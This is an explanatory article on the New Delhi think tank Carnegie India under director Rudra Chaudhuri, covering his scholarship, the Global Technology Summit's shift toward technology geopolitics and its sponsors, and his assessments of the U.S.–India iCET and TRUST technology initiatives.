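# Carnegie India under Rudra Chaudhuri, 2018 to 2026, and its work on technology and AI

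## Carnegie India and its directors, 2016 to 2026

Carnegie India is a think tank in New Delhi and part of the Washington-based Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which the industrialist Andrew Carnegie founded in 1910. It opened on 6 April 2016 (Carnegie India 2016) as the Endowment's sixth international centre, after Beijing, Beirut, Brussels, Moscow and Washington. Its first director, C. Raja Mohan, a foreign-policy scholar and newspaper columnist, served from 2016 to 2018. Rudra Chaudhuri, a historian of Indian diplomacy, was appointed in July 2018. In February 2026 the Endowment announced that Anit Mukherjee, a scholar of relations between soldiers and politicians, would succeed him, and Mukherjee took over in July 2026.

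Carnegie India divides its research into three programmes. Political economy covers economic regulation, public institutions and sectors such as finance and land. Security studies covers India's foreign and security policy, especially China, the borders and the Indo-Pacific. Technology and society, the broadest programme, covers data governance and privacy, semiconductors and defence technology, AI and biosafety, technology partnerships with the United States and the European Union, and digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared digital systems, such as identity and payments, on which governments and companies build services. Much of this work concerns technology geopolitics, the study of how states compete and cooperate over technologies such as chips, data and AI. It gives the centre close ties to India's foreign ministry, the Ministry of External Affairs (MEA), which co-hosts the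 centre's main conference, the Global Technology Summit.

The centre takes no institutional positions on public policy, and a notice under its publications attributes the views in them to their authors. Chaudhuri, his colleagues and visiting writers are therefore free to disagree with one another on subjects such as AI regulation and China. A director still has plenty of influence through hiring, choosing projects and deciding whom to invite to conferences.

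### The centre that Mohan built

The Endowment announced its plans on 12 January 2016. *India's newest think tank chief talks global leadership* (Igoe, 2016) notes that the new branch was the institution's first since the one in Beijing in 2010. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Announcing the Launch of Carnegie India* (2016), Mohan had been diplomatic editor and Washington correspondent of the *Hindu*, had taught at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi and the Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, and had sat on India's National Security Advisory Board. The managing director, Shivnath Thukral, had worked in business television and had run corporate branding at the Essar conglomerate.

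Indian and international donors funded the centre's start through a Founders Committee chaired by Naresh Chandra, a former cabinet secretary and ambassador to Washington, and Frank Wisner, a former American ambassador to India. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Launch of Carnegie India* (2016), Prime Minister Narendra Modi met the Endowment's president, William J. Burns, and members of its board, and said he hoped the centre would encourage research among the young and strengthen the partnership between India and the United States. Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, then foreign secretary, the most senior career official in the MEA, gave remarks for the launch. The centre therefore had the access to ministers and business leaders that later marked its conferences before Chaudhuri was involved.

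The plan was for Indians to lead and staff the centre, with an emphasis on training young scholars, and to build on decades of work on South Asia by the Endowment's researchers in Washington. At the launch, the Carnegie Endowment said the centre's research would cover the politics of economic reform, India's diplomacy and security, and the role of new technology in changing the country and its relations with other states. Work on technology began early, with the first Global Technology Summit in December 2016, eight months after the opening and well over a year before the change of director.

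### Chaudhuri's appointment and career

On 3 July 2018 the Endowment announced that Chaudhuri would succeed Mohan, who was to direct the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore and remain a nonresident fellow of Carnegie. The Carnegie Endowment's *Rudra Chaudhuri Named Next Director of Carnegie India* (2018) repeats the three research subjects of 2016, including technology, in the same words, so technology was already a research subject at the centre before Chaudhuri became director. The release does not present him as a technology specialist, and its biographical paragraph covers only war studies and diplomacy. Burns praised him as one of the best of "the next generation of Indian scholars".

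Chaudhuri took his first degree at St. Stephen's College in Delhi, a master's at Exeter and a doctorate in War Studies at King's College London. He taught at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College, and in 2009 became a lecturer, later senior lecturer, in War Studies at King's. According to the latest version of his official Carnegie Endowment biography, he held that post until 2022 but was on leave from 2018. In 2012 he established the Diplomatic Academy for South Asia at King's for the British foreign ministry. He directed it from 2013 to 2022, including during his first four years in New Delhi.

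Chaudhuri's articles before 2018 were about war and diplomacy. Carnegie India's *Rudra Chaudhuri*, an earlier version of the biography, lists studies of the campaign in Afghanistan, the origins of the friendship between Pakistan and China, and the 1965 war between India and Pakistan. In many of his articles, he uses archival research to challenge an accepted view. One from 2009 concerns the 1962 border war, when India asked the United States for arms against China. Historians had interpreted the request as the end of non-alignment, India's policy of joining neither Cold War bloc. Chaudhuri disagreed, and he later developed his argument into a book.

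### *Forged in Crisis* and its reviewers

*Forged in Crisis: India and the United States Since 1947* came out in Britain in 2013 and in the United States and South Asia in 2014. It follows the relationship through moments of high diplomatic risk, including the Korean War, the 1962 war, the American request for Indian troops in Iraq in 2003 and the civil nuclear agreement of 2005 to 2008. Chaudhuri argues that non-alignment, which critics had treated as a refusal to deal with great powers, was a way of dealing with them. Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, called it "engagement without entanglement", meaning that India would take economic and military help where it could get it but accept no conditions that limited its independence.

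According to a review titled *Forged in Crisis* (2015), Chaudhuri argues that India's existing policy survived the war of 1962, though Nehru's request to President Kennedy for military assistance could look like choosing a side. He reads Nehru's letters as expressing a strain between old habits of policy and the pressure of the war. Later events support this reading. Western governments tried to tie the aid to a settlement with Pakistan over Kashmir, Nehru refused, and by 1963 Washington had dropped the condition. *US-India* (MacDonald 2014), a review by a former Reuters bureau chief in India, describes the same pattern in later chapters. Indira Gandhi signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971 and resumed dealings with the Americans after the war with Pakistan. A Hindu nationalist government debated sending troops to Iraq, declined, and defended its position in Nehru's vocabulary. In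 the nuclear agreement, India gained access to nuclear trade while keeping its weapons programme outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chaudhuri concludes that India "will never be an ally of the US" but that the relationship is strong enough to withstand quarrels.

Reviewers mostly admired the book. Mashru (2014), in *Book Review*, thought that Chaudhuri "emphatically" succeeded in overturning the standard view of non-alignment. Kanti Bajpai, a scholar of Indian foreign policy at the National University of Singapore, judged it the best book on the subject in twenty years "by a wide margin", though this quotation comes from a selection of praise on Chaudhuri's own page at Carnegie India's parent organisation. The same selection includes MacDonald's summary of the book but omits the objection.

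MacDonald accepts most of the history but argues that Chaudhuri has, without meaning to, portrayed a country that pursues its interests ruthlessly while presenting itself as a victim. If India always takes the help and keeps its freedom, MacDonald argues, then American attempts to draw it into a tighter alliance have a poor record, and Washington should ask what it expects to get. Chaudhuri sees the same episodes as evidence of a lasting relationship.

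Meera Kumar's *Book review* (Gateway House, 2014) mentions a school of thought that saw India's talk of autonomy as only a disguise for getting aid, a view Chaudhuri rejects. Yet Kumar's own summary, that India got what it wanted in the late 1940s, in 1962 and in the nuclear deal, fits that view quite well. Cases where India put principle ahead of its material interests support Chaudhuri better. Soon after independence, India badly needed American food, but Nehru still held out for terms of mutual advantage. This baffled officials in Washington, and it is hard to explain if the talk of autonomy was only a way to get aid.

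The book also connected Chaudhuri with his future employer. In April 2014, four years before his appointment, he presented it at the Endowment in Washington at an event called *A Complicated Arrangement*.

### Borders and the Emergency

The research Chaudhuri brought to New Delhi had little to do with technology policy. One project concerned the Line of Control, which separates Indian-administered from Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The two armies regularly accused each other of breaking the ceasefire there, and in 2016 tension rose enough that British officials worried about escalation. But nobody had data to test predictions against, and it was unclear what each side counted as a violation. Chaudhuri was principal investigator at King's for the project, part of the British Academy's *Mapping Borders*, which aimed to build the first open data set of ceasefire violations. A second project,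 which the academy lists as *Living on the Line of Control*, proposed to measure how the violence affected residents' daily lives and development on both sides of the line.

At Carnegie India this widened into a project on violent incidents and infrastructure along India's borders generally. The centre published a book from it in May 2025. *Violence and Development Along the India-Pakistan Border in Jammu and Kashmir* (Pal, Krishna and Chadha, 2025) examines how cross-border violence affects communities on the Indian side. Chaudhuri is not among its authors.

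The other project was historical. From June 1975 to March 1977, Indira Gandhi's government ruled India under a state of emergency. It suspended fundamental rights, left the courts nearly powerless and let the security services arrest people without explanation. Indians know the domestic story well. Chaudhuri (2018) describes his article *Re-reading the Indian Emergency* as the first contribution to the period's diplomatic history. The article, which the centre posted seven weeks after his appointment, draws on declassified papers in Indian, American and British archives and on more than 300 newspaper articles.

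He later gave a version for general readers in ThePrint's *West read Emergency wrong. India's democracy mattered little to US, UK, Russia*. Foreign newspapers denounced India as a dictatorship, but foreign governments kept dealing with it much as before. Harold Wilson's cabinet adopted "business as usual" as its internal policy, and Moscow approved of the Emergency outright. American intelligence analysts correctly expected Gandhi to stay in office for at least a year, but wrongly expected the Congress party to win whenever an election came. Washington did later turn on Gandhi, which is awkward for the argument. By the end of 1976 the Ford administration was withholding loans, and American officials were openly calling India a police state. Chaudhuri attributes this to Gandhi's repeated accusations that the CIA was plotting to remove her, and the timing supports him, because the arrests and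 censorship had been going on for well over a year by then. Archives of this kind are good evidence of what officials told one another, but weaker evidence of whether press criticism had slower effects that no one wrote down.

A book on the global history of the Emergency was to follow. The latest official biography lists *Forged in Crisis* and an edited volume, *War and Peace in Contemporary India* (2022), but no book on the Emergency.

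### When technology entered the biography

Official biographies are modest evidence, but some are dated, and they show how a director wished to appear. *Globalization in the Age of Coronavirus with Rudra Chaudhuri* (2020), an episode of the centre's podcast Interpreting India, introduced Chaudhuri on 2 April 2020, when he had been director for nearly two years, as a scholar of South Asian diplomatic history and contemporary security. The introduction then mentioned the Emergency book and the border project, but not technology.

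The author's note to the 2022 volume, which survives on a bookseller's page, Abbey's' *War and Peace in Contemporary India*, describes him as working on security and "increasingly on the future of technology diplomacy". ITU's *Rudra Chaudhuri* (2023), a September 2023 note from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, lists his research as diplomatic history, security, and the role of emerging technologies and DPI "in diplomacy, statecraft, and development". It adds the Global Technology Summit and drops the Emergency and the borders. The Endowment's final version keeps this wording and features a paper he wrote with his colleague Konark Bhandari on iCET, the U.S.-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology.

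His official description therefore began to mention technology between April 2020 and September 2023, probably around 2022. Copies that don't show when the text was written can be misleading. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, still has the old text, which doesn't mention technology, on a page marked "last updated" in April 2025, a year and a half after the newer version was in use.

The centre had worked on technology since 2016, before Chaudhuri took up the subject, and his colleagues did much of the specialist work. In a group episode of Interpreting India, Bhandari spoke about semiconductors and space, Anirudh Burman about policy for new technology sectors and Priyadarshini D. about digital currencies, while Chaudhuri discussed foreign policy and the role of think tanks. He also continued to work in his older field, and in May 2025 he wrote about India's airstrikes in Pakistan.

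### The change of director in 2026

On 3 February 2026 the Endowment announced Anit Mukherjee as the next director, starting in July. Arun K. Singh, a former Indian ambassador to the United States and France, would take "a leadership role" in the interim. The Carnegie Endowment's *Anit Mukherjee Joins Carnegie India as Director* (2026) says Chaudhuri led the centre from 2018 but gives no reason for his departure.

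Mukherjee, like Chaudhuri, came from King's College London, where he taught at the India Institute. Before that he spent ten years at the Rajaratnam School in Singapore, where Mohan had also taught. He is a former major in the Indian Army, and his best-known book, *The Absent Dialogue*, is about how Indian politicians, bureaucrats and military officers deal with one another and how they fail to. Carnegie India lists his areas of expertise as India, South Asia, security and defence. All three directors came to the post from foreign policy and security. But in the handover announcement, the Endowment's vice president for studies, Evan Feigenbaum, said the India story was increasingly about exporting ideas and platforms developed there, and gave digital technologies as the example.

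Chaudhuri moved to the Observer Research Foundation, another New Delhi think tank, where he is a vice president. The foundation's description of his work begins with the role of technology and innovation in diplomacy and statecraft. Mohan had been a distinguished fellow at the foundation before Carnegie India opened.

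## How the Global Technology Summit grew and who shaped it

The Global Technology Summit (GTS) brings ministers, officials, company executives and researchers together for about three days to discuss technology policy. Carnegie India held ten between December 2016 and December 2026, two under Mohan, seven under Chaudhuri and the latest under Mukherjee. It held none in 2024, when it ran a smaller event, the Innovation Dialogue.

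| Edition | Place | Theme | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Bengaluru | The Future of India's Digital Economy | |
| December 2017 | Bengaluru | The Road Ahead: Navigating Technology and Diplomacy | |
| December 2018 | Bengaluru | Technology and Society: Getting the Balance Right | |
| December 2019 | Bengaluru | The Future of Data | |
| December 2020 | Online | Geopolitics of Technology | "Largest one yet" |
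| December 2021 | New Delhi and online | Global Meets Local | |
| November–December 2022 | New Delhi and online | Geopolitics of Technology | |
| December 2023 | New Delhi | Geopolitics of Technology | |
| April 2025 | New Delhi | Sambhavna ("possibilities") | 98 speakers, 2,002 people attending in person |
| December 2026 | New Delhi | Pravaah ("flow") | More than 350 speakers and participants expected |

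Speaker numbers give a rough idea of growth in the earlier years. The agenda that Carnegie India (2017) issued for Mohan's second summit lists about 60 speakers and chairs. The lists for Chaudhuri's first two summits have about 45 names each, and the 2020 list has about 95, close to the 98 of 2025. So the summit doubled in one year under Chaudhuri instead of growing steadily. The jump came when the pandemic moved it online and a minister in Togo or Austria could take part without flying. The 2026 figure, from an official statement reported in IANS's *India to host 10th edition of Global Technology Summit from Dec 2* (2026), is a forecast and counts participants as well as speakers.

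### The turn to geopolitics

The first summit was mainly about India's economy. According to Carnegie India's *2016 Global Technology Summit* (2016), the organisers wanted a way of handling new technology that met everyone's concerns "without hindering technological progress or core national interests". The centre edited a special issue of the magazine *Seminar* beforehand and set up a Technology Forum with support from Indian technology leaders. Jaishankar, then foreign secretary, spoke in Bengaluru. His main point, according to CIOReview's *Foreign Secretary Dr. S. Jaishankar stresses the need for better engagement* (2016), was that technology could speed up economic development.

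A year later Mohan added diplomacy to the title, according to Carnegie India's *2017 Global Technology Summit* (2017). Jaishankar and the Japanese ambassador were to open the event with a session on "technology diplomacy", chaired by Mohan. A panel on joint work between India and Japan followed, and Israeli officials were scheduled to discuss innovation. Most of the remaining sessions covered domestic subjects such as mobile payments, electric cars and smart cities.

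Chaudhuri's first two summits covered less foreign policy than this. Carnegie India's *2018 Global Technology Summit* (2018) lists a 40-minute session called "Technology and Diplomacy", again chaired by Mohan, on a programme that also covers cancer therapy, gene editing and 5G for villages. The defence magazine FORCE's *Global Technology Summit held with focus on "Technology and Society"* (2018) mentions a heated debate about the military's role in cybersecurity. The next summit, held in the first week of December 2019, was about data. Carnegie India's *2019 Global Technology Summit* (2019) lists panels on privacy, financial technology, 5G and fighting pandemics.

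The change came in 2020, when Carnegie India (2020) argued in the programme's welcome note that technology can divide the world as well as connect it, and that each country's approach to technology and standards "tends to set new terms in international affairs". One workshop dealt with "decoupling", the attempt by countries including India to depend less on Chinese technology by banning apps and changing supply chains. On the first evening Chaudhuri moderated a conversation between Jaishankar and Burns, the Endowment's president. Chaudhuri's speaker biography on Carnegie India's event page still listed his main interests as diplomatic history and security.

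"Geopolitics of Technology" was the theme of three of the four summits from 2020 to 2023, and sessions increasingly dealt with conflict. Carnegie India's *2021 Global Technology Summit* included a panel on the AUKUS submarine agreement between Australia, Britain and the United States. The *2022 Global Technology Summit* added the war in Ukraine, semiconductor partnerships and the exclusion of Russian banks from the SWIFT payments network. At the *2023 Global Technology Summit*, subjects included export controls, computing power and military uses of AI.

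Mohan had therefore already brought technology and diplomacy together, and Chaudhuri made competition between states the summit's usual subject. It is harder to tell how much of that was Chaudhuri's own choice, because the pandemic, the break with Chinese suppliers and the war in Ukraine would have pushed any director of a foreign-policy institute in the same direction. Mukherjee's first summit also kept to the subject. Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026) describes the summit's focus as consolidating partnerships while countries reduce risky dependencies and rearrange their supply chains.

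### The ministry and the move to New Delhi

The first four summits took place in Bengaluru, the capital of the state of Karnataka and the centre of India's software industry. After the online edition of 2020, the summit resumed in New Delhi, where the MEA, the foreign embassies and Carnegie India are based. The organisers gave no reason for the move in their programmes. The guests also changed. In Bengaluru, Karnataka's ministers had addressed the summit alongside local scientists and company founders. In 2021 Jaishankar introduced Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister. That year's programme also included the British foreign secretary and ministers from France, Slovenia and Vietnam. The 2022 agenda included Japan's minister of economic security and the European Commission's Margrethe Vestager. Karnataka's government still supported the event in 2022, according to Asianet Newsable's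 *Carnegie India Global Technology Summit to kick off on November 29* (2022).

The ministry's formal role changed at about the same time. In 2016 Carnegie India described the summit as "supported by" the MEA. Senior MEA officials gave keynotes in 2018 and 2019, but the centre's pages for those years mention no co-host. The 2020 programme describes the summit as "co-hosted and supported by" the ministry, and "co-hosted" then became the usual wording. The change had therefore happened by December 2020, two years into Chaudhuri's directorship and in the same year as the new theme. It is unclear from the wording what money or staff the ministry contributes, or whether it has a say in choosing speakers.

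Indian diplomats later made the arrangement sound older than it was. The Embassy of India in Lima (2022) described every summit since 2016 as a collaboration with the Ministry of External Affairs. The High Commission of India in Canberra, in *Global Technology Summit 2022* (2022), called the conference "India's annual flagship event on Geotechnology", held since 2016 and co-hosted by the ministry and Carnegie India. Carnegie India calls it the centre's own flagship event. The difference matters to foreign guests, who may want to know whether a think tank or a government is inviting them.

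Jaishankar has been part of the summit for longer than any director, so the foreign ministry's interest in it did not depend on Chaudhuri. He spoke as foreign secretary in 2016, sent a video message as foreign minister in 2019, and appeared in 2020, 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026. Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026) reports that at the latest summit he described the world as an "unstable equilibrium" in which technology spreads too fast for any country to control the international order as tightly as before.

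The MEA also works with organisations other than Carnegie India. A three-day Technology Dialogue ended in Bengaluru in the same week as the tenth summit. According to Prokerala's *India advances global tech diplomacy, cooperation through Technology Dialogue 2026* (2026), the government's principal scientific adviser convened it with the MEA, the Indian Institute of Science and the Observer Research Foundation, among others.

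### Inside the April 2025 summit

The ninth summit, at the Oberoi hotel in New Delhi, was Chaudhuri's last as director. Carnegie India's *Report 2025* (2025) counts 98 speakers, more than 180 participants in closed-door meetings and over 6,400 registrations. The 2,002 people who came in person made it the best-attended edition so far. The online figures are less reliable, because the report lists about 1.55 million video views for the news agency ANI but a total of only 592,043 for ANI, ThePrint and Asianet combined.

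Jaishankar opened the public part with an address and a conversation with Chaudhuri. Jaishankar argued that technology had become central to the Trump administration's idea of American greatness, and that India could use its talent and data to skip stages of development. Panels followed on subjects including AI, space, cybersecurity, trade and DPI. Much of the summit's detailed policy discussion happens off the record.

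Two of the closed-door meetings were "Track 1.5" dialogues, in which officials and outside experts talk informally. In these, Indians and Americans discussed AI infrastructure and the supply of pharmaceutical ingredients. Other groups discussed nuclear cooperation, cybersecurity and AI in agriculture. Carnegie India and the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation that works on transatlantic relations, held a forum for senior officials from India, Europe and the United States.

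The centre published the main recommendations without attributing them to individuals. On AI infrastructure, participants wanted Washington to revise the diffusion rule, a since-scrapped U.S. rule from January 2025 that sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced AI chips. They argued that its limits on chips worked against TRUST, the new U.S.-India technology initiative. They also wanted a more reliable power supply for data centres, and American support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The published recommendations on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek appear under the cybersecurity heading, and some of those on cybersecurity appear under DeepSeek.

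Another closed-door session helped plan the AI Impact Summit that India was to host in 2026. Its recommendations were to involve small businesses and countries of the Global South, to focus on uses in health, agriculture and education, and to build on the voluntary commitments companies had made at earlier AI summits. They also included an AI safety institute "rooted in democratic values".

Carnegie India returned to the subject in its second Innovation Dialogue, on 11 December 2025. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit* describes these dialogues as more technical than the main summit, with engineers, start-ups and investors as well as officials. Lokmat Times' *Carnegie India to host Global Technology Summit an innovation dialogue in Delhi* (2025) reports that the MEA co-hosted this one too, and that it was an official preliminary event for the AI Impact Summit. Carnegie India therefore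 had a formal part in the preparations, but this does not show that the April recommendations changed anything. Some of them, such as attention to the Global South, were already familiar themes of Indian diplomacy.

Students have taken part in the summit since Chaudhuri's first year. In December 2018 the centre started a series of workshops on the benefits and risks of new technologies, and the 2020 edition offered five, on subjects from vaccine research to open-source software. A Young Ambassadors programme came later, and its third group, in 2025, included students of engineering, law, business and public policy, who could attend both public and closed-door discussions. The centre has published a report on every summit from 2016 to 2025 and on both dialogues.

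### Access and independence

The argument for working so closely with the government and companies is that they make the decisions. A panel of academics can criticise a limit on chip exports, but a private meeting with Indian and American officials can work out which part of the rule causes trouble and what Washington might accept. Officials also speak more freely off the record. The discussions can come close to government policy. Participants in the 2025 session on nuclear energy wanted India to amend its law on liability for nuclear accidents, and Jaishankar acknowledged the same need in his public conversation with Chaudhuri. The government already had a target of 100 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2047, so the participants seem to have agreed with it rather than persuaded it.

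The same closeness could affect what the summit discusses. A co-host can discourage awkward subjects without forbidding them, and a company that supports a conference on technology policy has an interest in the policies under discussion. According to Carnegie India, Tata Trusts was the philanthropy partner in 2025. Eight of the eleven "summit partners" were American technology companies: Amazon, Google, IBM, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm and Salesforce. The others were the payments company Mastercard, Germany's SAP and India's Tata Consultancy Services. The centre also had "knowledge partners", including the Gates Foundation, the German Marshall Fund, Co-Develop, the EkStep Foundation, Premji Invest and the Centre for Grand Strategy at King's College London, Chaudhuri's former employer. The 2020 programme had a category for a "session partner", which suggests that a sponsor could be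 linked to a particular session.

Some of the publicity also came through partners. BloombergQuint's brand studio, which produces content with paying clients, produced *Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit Lays Roadmaps For Global Meets Local*, on the 2021 edition. In 2025 Carnegie India put together four opinion pieces for Asianet News, its media partner, which published them in six Indian languages.

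People have also moved between the institution and the companies. Thukral, Carnegie India's first managing director, had become Facebook's policy director for India and South Asia by December 2017, when he was due to chair a panel at the summit. He was on the programme again in 2018 and 2019. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was on the 2022 programme as president of the Carnegie Endowment and returned in 2026 as chief global affairs officer of the AI company Anthropic.

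The programmes give some support to the concern about the agenda, but the evidence is mixed. The first day in 2022 was titled "India's Digital Way: The Road to G20", and the government's chief G20 negotiator gave a keynote. India was about to take over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. A ministry might have asked for such a day, but any conference organiser looking for a timely subject might also have chosen it. The organisers were openly sceptical of data localisation, the requirement to store data within a country, which was a policy in the Indian government's draft law. In 2020 they questioned whether localisation would achieve its aims, and in a 2022 panel description they asked why the case for it persisted despite the benefits of free data flows. This scepticism counts against the idea that co-hosting silenced criticism of the government, but it was also the position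 that large technology companies preferred, and Meta had a speaker on the 2022 panel.

The 2025 recommendation on open-weight models is ambiguous in the same way. Meta, a summit partner, was then a leading American publisher of such models and stood to gain if the US government did not put export controls on them. Indian developers also stood to gain, because they could use the models without asking an American company for access. The published recommendations do not connect the proposal to Meta.

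Critics also spoke at the summit. In 2018 Facebook's deputy chief privacy officer shared a panel on data flows with Sunil Abraham of the Center for Internet and Society, a digital-rights research group, and Smriti Parsheera, a researcher at a public-finance institute. In 2026 a panel on digital sovereignty had speakers from Anthropic, IBM, the data-centre company Nxtra by Airtel, Mozilla and a German institute that studies China. Kishore Balaji of IBM argued that "a fully sovereign stack may not be possible or even necessary", according to Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* (2026). IBM sells parts of the stack, so this position serves its commercial interests. But Linda Griffin of Mozilla warned about dependence on suppliers, and Cuéllar defended some export controls, almost twenty months after participants at the 2025 summit had asked Washington to loosen them.

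*India's Race of Technology and Digitisation* (Polcumpally, 2022) is an outside commentary on selected summit sessions from December 2021, mainly a panel on data and a conversation about India's digital economy. Arun Teja Polcumpally, a doctoral fellow at the Jindal School of International Affairs, had attended most of the summits. He based the commentary on a close reading of the sessions and did not count speakers or topics across the programme or investigate funding.

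On the data panel, Amazon's Rahul Jain complained that compliance had become harder for companies because the number of countries with data laws had risen from 35 in 2017 to 62 in 2021. Michael Nelson of the Carnegie Endowment doubted that governments could agree on a single framework, and Ralf Sauer of the European Commission defended rules that bind governments as well as companies. Polcumpally found "a wide gap" in understanding between people who build technology and people who make policy, and no consensus on regulating data flows. In the other session, an audience member asked how anyone could be sure that innovation funds were going to society's real problems. Sahil Kini, a founder of the financial technology company Setu, replied that finding those problems was the private sector's job. Polcumpally thought this would be too expensive for a new company and wanted the government to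 set up research teams to study the social effects of technology in advance.

Polcumpally argues in the essay that policy discussions "should not be done in closed rooms" and that officials should take the results to civil society and universities. The argument is about policymaking in general, but it applies well to a conference with many private sessions. Publishing recommendations only partly answers this objection, because outsiders can read the conclusions but can't see who argued for them or what the group rejected.

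Polcumpally is less reliable on the government's views. The essay reports the second session's moderator, an electronics ministry official, as saying that an "AI stack" had been the first wave of India's digitisation, and treats this as the ministry's opinion. Carnegie India made almost the same claim in its description of the session, but about the India Stack, the country's existing identity and payment systems. The moderator was probably repeating the organisers' text, and Polcumpally seems to have confused the two stacks.

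To address doubts about its independence, Carnegie India names its partners, and its 2018 and 2019 programmes carried its usual notice that it takes no institutional positions. The notice covers opinions but not who chooses the topics and speakers. Readers can check the named partners for conflicts of interest, but only partly in 2025, because that year's list doesn't give the size of each contribution or connect any company to a particular session.

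## The case for treating technology as foreign policy

An Indian company may need a licence from Washington before it can buy an advanced chip or help build an American jet engine. An American chipmaker that wants to open a factory in India needs subsidies, tax rulings and clearances from New Delhi. Chaudhuri argues that bargaining over such permissions is now a central part of diplomacy, and that India does best when it bargains within a lasting partnership. *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)* (Chaudhuri and Bhandari, 2024) makes this argument most fully. It assesses the technology initiative that the Indian government ran with the Biden administration.

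The argument begins with the American and Indian desire for supply chains that depend less on Chinese factories. India has had its own reasons to want this since border relations with China broke down in 2020. In May 2023 Chinese regulators alleged serious security risks in memory chips from the American firm Micron, a move the press interpreted as retaliation for American industrial policy. By June Micron had announced a plant in India. Chaudhuri and Bhandari think it unlikely that the company would have come without the dispute between the United States and China.

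India also has more to offer than it did twenty years ago, including private space companies and about a quarter of the world's chip designers. In return it can hope for factories, a wider choice of arms suppliers and a say in technical standards. But companies cannot lift export controls or rewrite tax rules, so diplomats and security officials have to do it.

None of this requires an alliance. Chaudhuri and Bhandari expect India to stay close to Russia, and argue that Washington benefits from India's trusted channel to Moscow. *Forged in Crisis* describes a similar India, one that accepts help but keeps its freedom. The two governments also want different things. Some Americans ask whether India can help them beat China in technology, while Indian officials mainly want economic development. A chip plant can serve both aims, but the partnership weakens if Washington loses interest in competing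 with China.

### How iCET ran and what it delivered

iCET began as a few sentences in the official summary of a meeting between Joe Biden and Narendra Modi in Tokyo in May 2022. Their national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, launched it formally in January 2023. The two countries' national security councils led it, with support from the State Department and the MEA, so that senior officials could push slower departments to act. Chaudhuri (2023), in *What is the United States-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)?*, stressed that it was not meant to produce a single deal. Officials worked on several technologies at once, published lists of commitments and met to review them. They also set up a Strategic Trade Dialogue on export controls and INDUS-X, a network that introduced defence start-ups to investors, military buyers and licensing officials.

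Chaudhuri and Bhandari concluded that iCET was delivering, though unevenly. They compared the promises in a joint statement of June 2023 with later official factsheets and with what officials and executives, mostly unnamed, told them. They admitted that governments pad such statements, that several of the deals were older than iCET, and that nobody could say how those deals would have fared without it. They called their approach "participant observation". Carnegie India had hosted the first large informal iCET meeting at its December 2022 summit, and Chaudhuri and Bhandari helped to run later ones. This gave them access that an outside auditor would lack, but also a stake in the conclusion.

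| Area | Progress by October 2024 | Unfinished business |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | Micron's $2.75 billion assembly and testing plant under construction in Gujarat | A second American study of India's chip industry, holding up access to a State Department fund |
| Space | India's signature on the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring space | Delays to NISAR, a joint radar satellite |
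| Export controls | Some licences in three or four months instead of a year or more | Paperwork that deters firms from applying |
| Defence | A contract for 31 MQ-9B drones | An agreement to make General Electric jet engines in India; a joint investment fund |
| AI | Informal meetings of officials and experts | Almost everything else |
| Biotechnology | Workshops and a new initiative called Bio-X | A structure to connect researchers, companies and regulators |

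The Micron plant is the best-known success and the hardest to credit to iCET. Micron promised $825 million, and Indian public money covered the other 70 percent. Indian officials settled the company's tax treatment in less than six months, though comparable cases can take six years. Chaudhuri and Bhandari concede that the investment was not a direct result of iCET, but think the new mood helped speed up the tax agreement. Even without iCET, the government had good reason to hurry because it was putting almost $2 billion into the plant.

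The drone contract is better evidence. The idea dated from at least 2016. While Congress was considering the sale, American officials were dealing with an alleged plot to kill someone on American soil, purportedly linked to Indian security forces. The chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the sale only after months of talks with the administration, and the two governments signed the contract in October 2024. The deal plausibly needed sponsors as senior as iCET's to go through.

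Easier export controls did not always lead to more trade. Since 2018 India has had an exemption that lets American exporters send it many controlled goods without individual licences. Other countries used the exemption for about $1.3 billion of trade, but India's figure for 2022 was only $7.7 million. Chaudhuri and Bhandari say this needs to be better understood.

Some economists see the chip programme as a prestige project that creates few jobs for the money, in a contest where Malaysia and Vietnam are far ahead. Chaudhuri and Bhandari reply that the subsidies also bring resilience and a place in supply chains that other countries trust. They predicted eight to ten assembly and testing plants by 2026, with up to 60,000 direct jobs. In December 2025 Chaudhuri counted more than ten semiconductor projects under way, but that total included fabrication and other manufacturing, so it does not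 show whether the prediction came true.

The paper's recommendations mostly address the gaps in the table. It proposes that Washington give more Indian companies "validated end-user" status, which lets exporters ship them approved goods without a separate licence each time. Only General Electric's Indian arm had this status, compared with ten entities in China. The paper also recommends that India pay for a legal team to help small firms with American applications that can run to 800 pages. It calls for professional managers to run the defence fund, a Bio-X summit, and talks on how export controls might affect AI models.

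They were less sure about iCET's structure. It moved quickly because a few committed officials drove it, so it could stall when those officials left. The authors considered giving the two foreign ministries a formal share of the leadership, bringing in several other ministries, or replacing iCET altogether. They warned only against adding so much administration that it lost its speed.

### TRUST and the return of Trump

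Trump and Modi announced TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology) on 13 February 2025, less than a month after Trump took office. Chaudhuri, Mohanty and colleagues write in *100 Days of TRUST and Trump* (2025) that the initiative kept INDUS-X and gave more attention to pharmaceuticals and AI, where iCET had done little. The two governments promised a joint plan for AI infrastructure within the year. The plan was meant to bring American-made equipment to Indian data centres, remove obstacles to financing and powering them, and support new models and applications.

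In his chapter, Chaudhuri welcomed the ambition but gave reasons for caution. Much of the wider joint statement depended on a trade agreement that did not yet exist, and the White House was treating India's nuclear liability law as a test. American officials insisted that TRUST had nothing to do with China, although competition with China had motivated Biden's officials to clear the way for engines, drones and chip plants. Chaudhuri could not tell where India stood in the White House's strategy. He wanted the national security advisers to lead TRUST, as they had led iCET, and thought handing it to their deputies would be a mistake.

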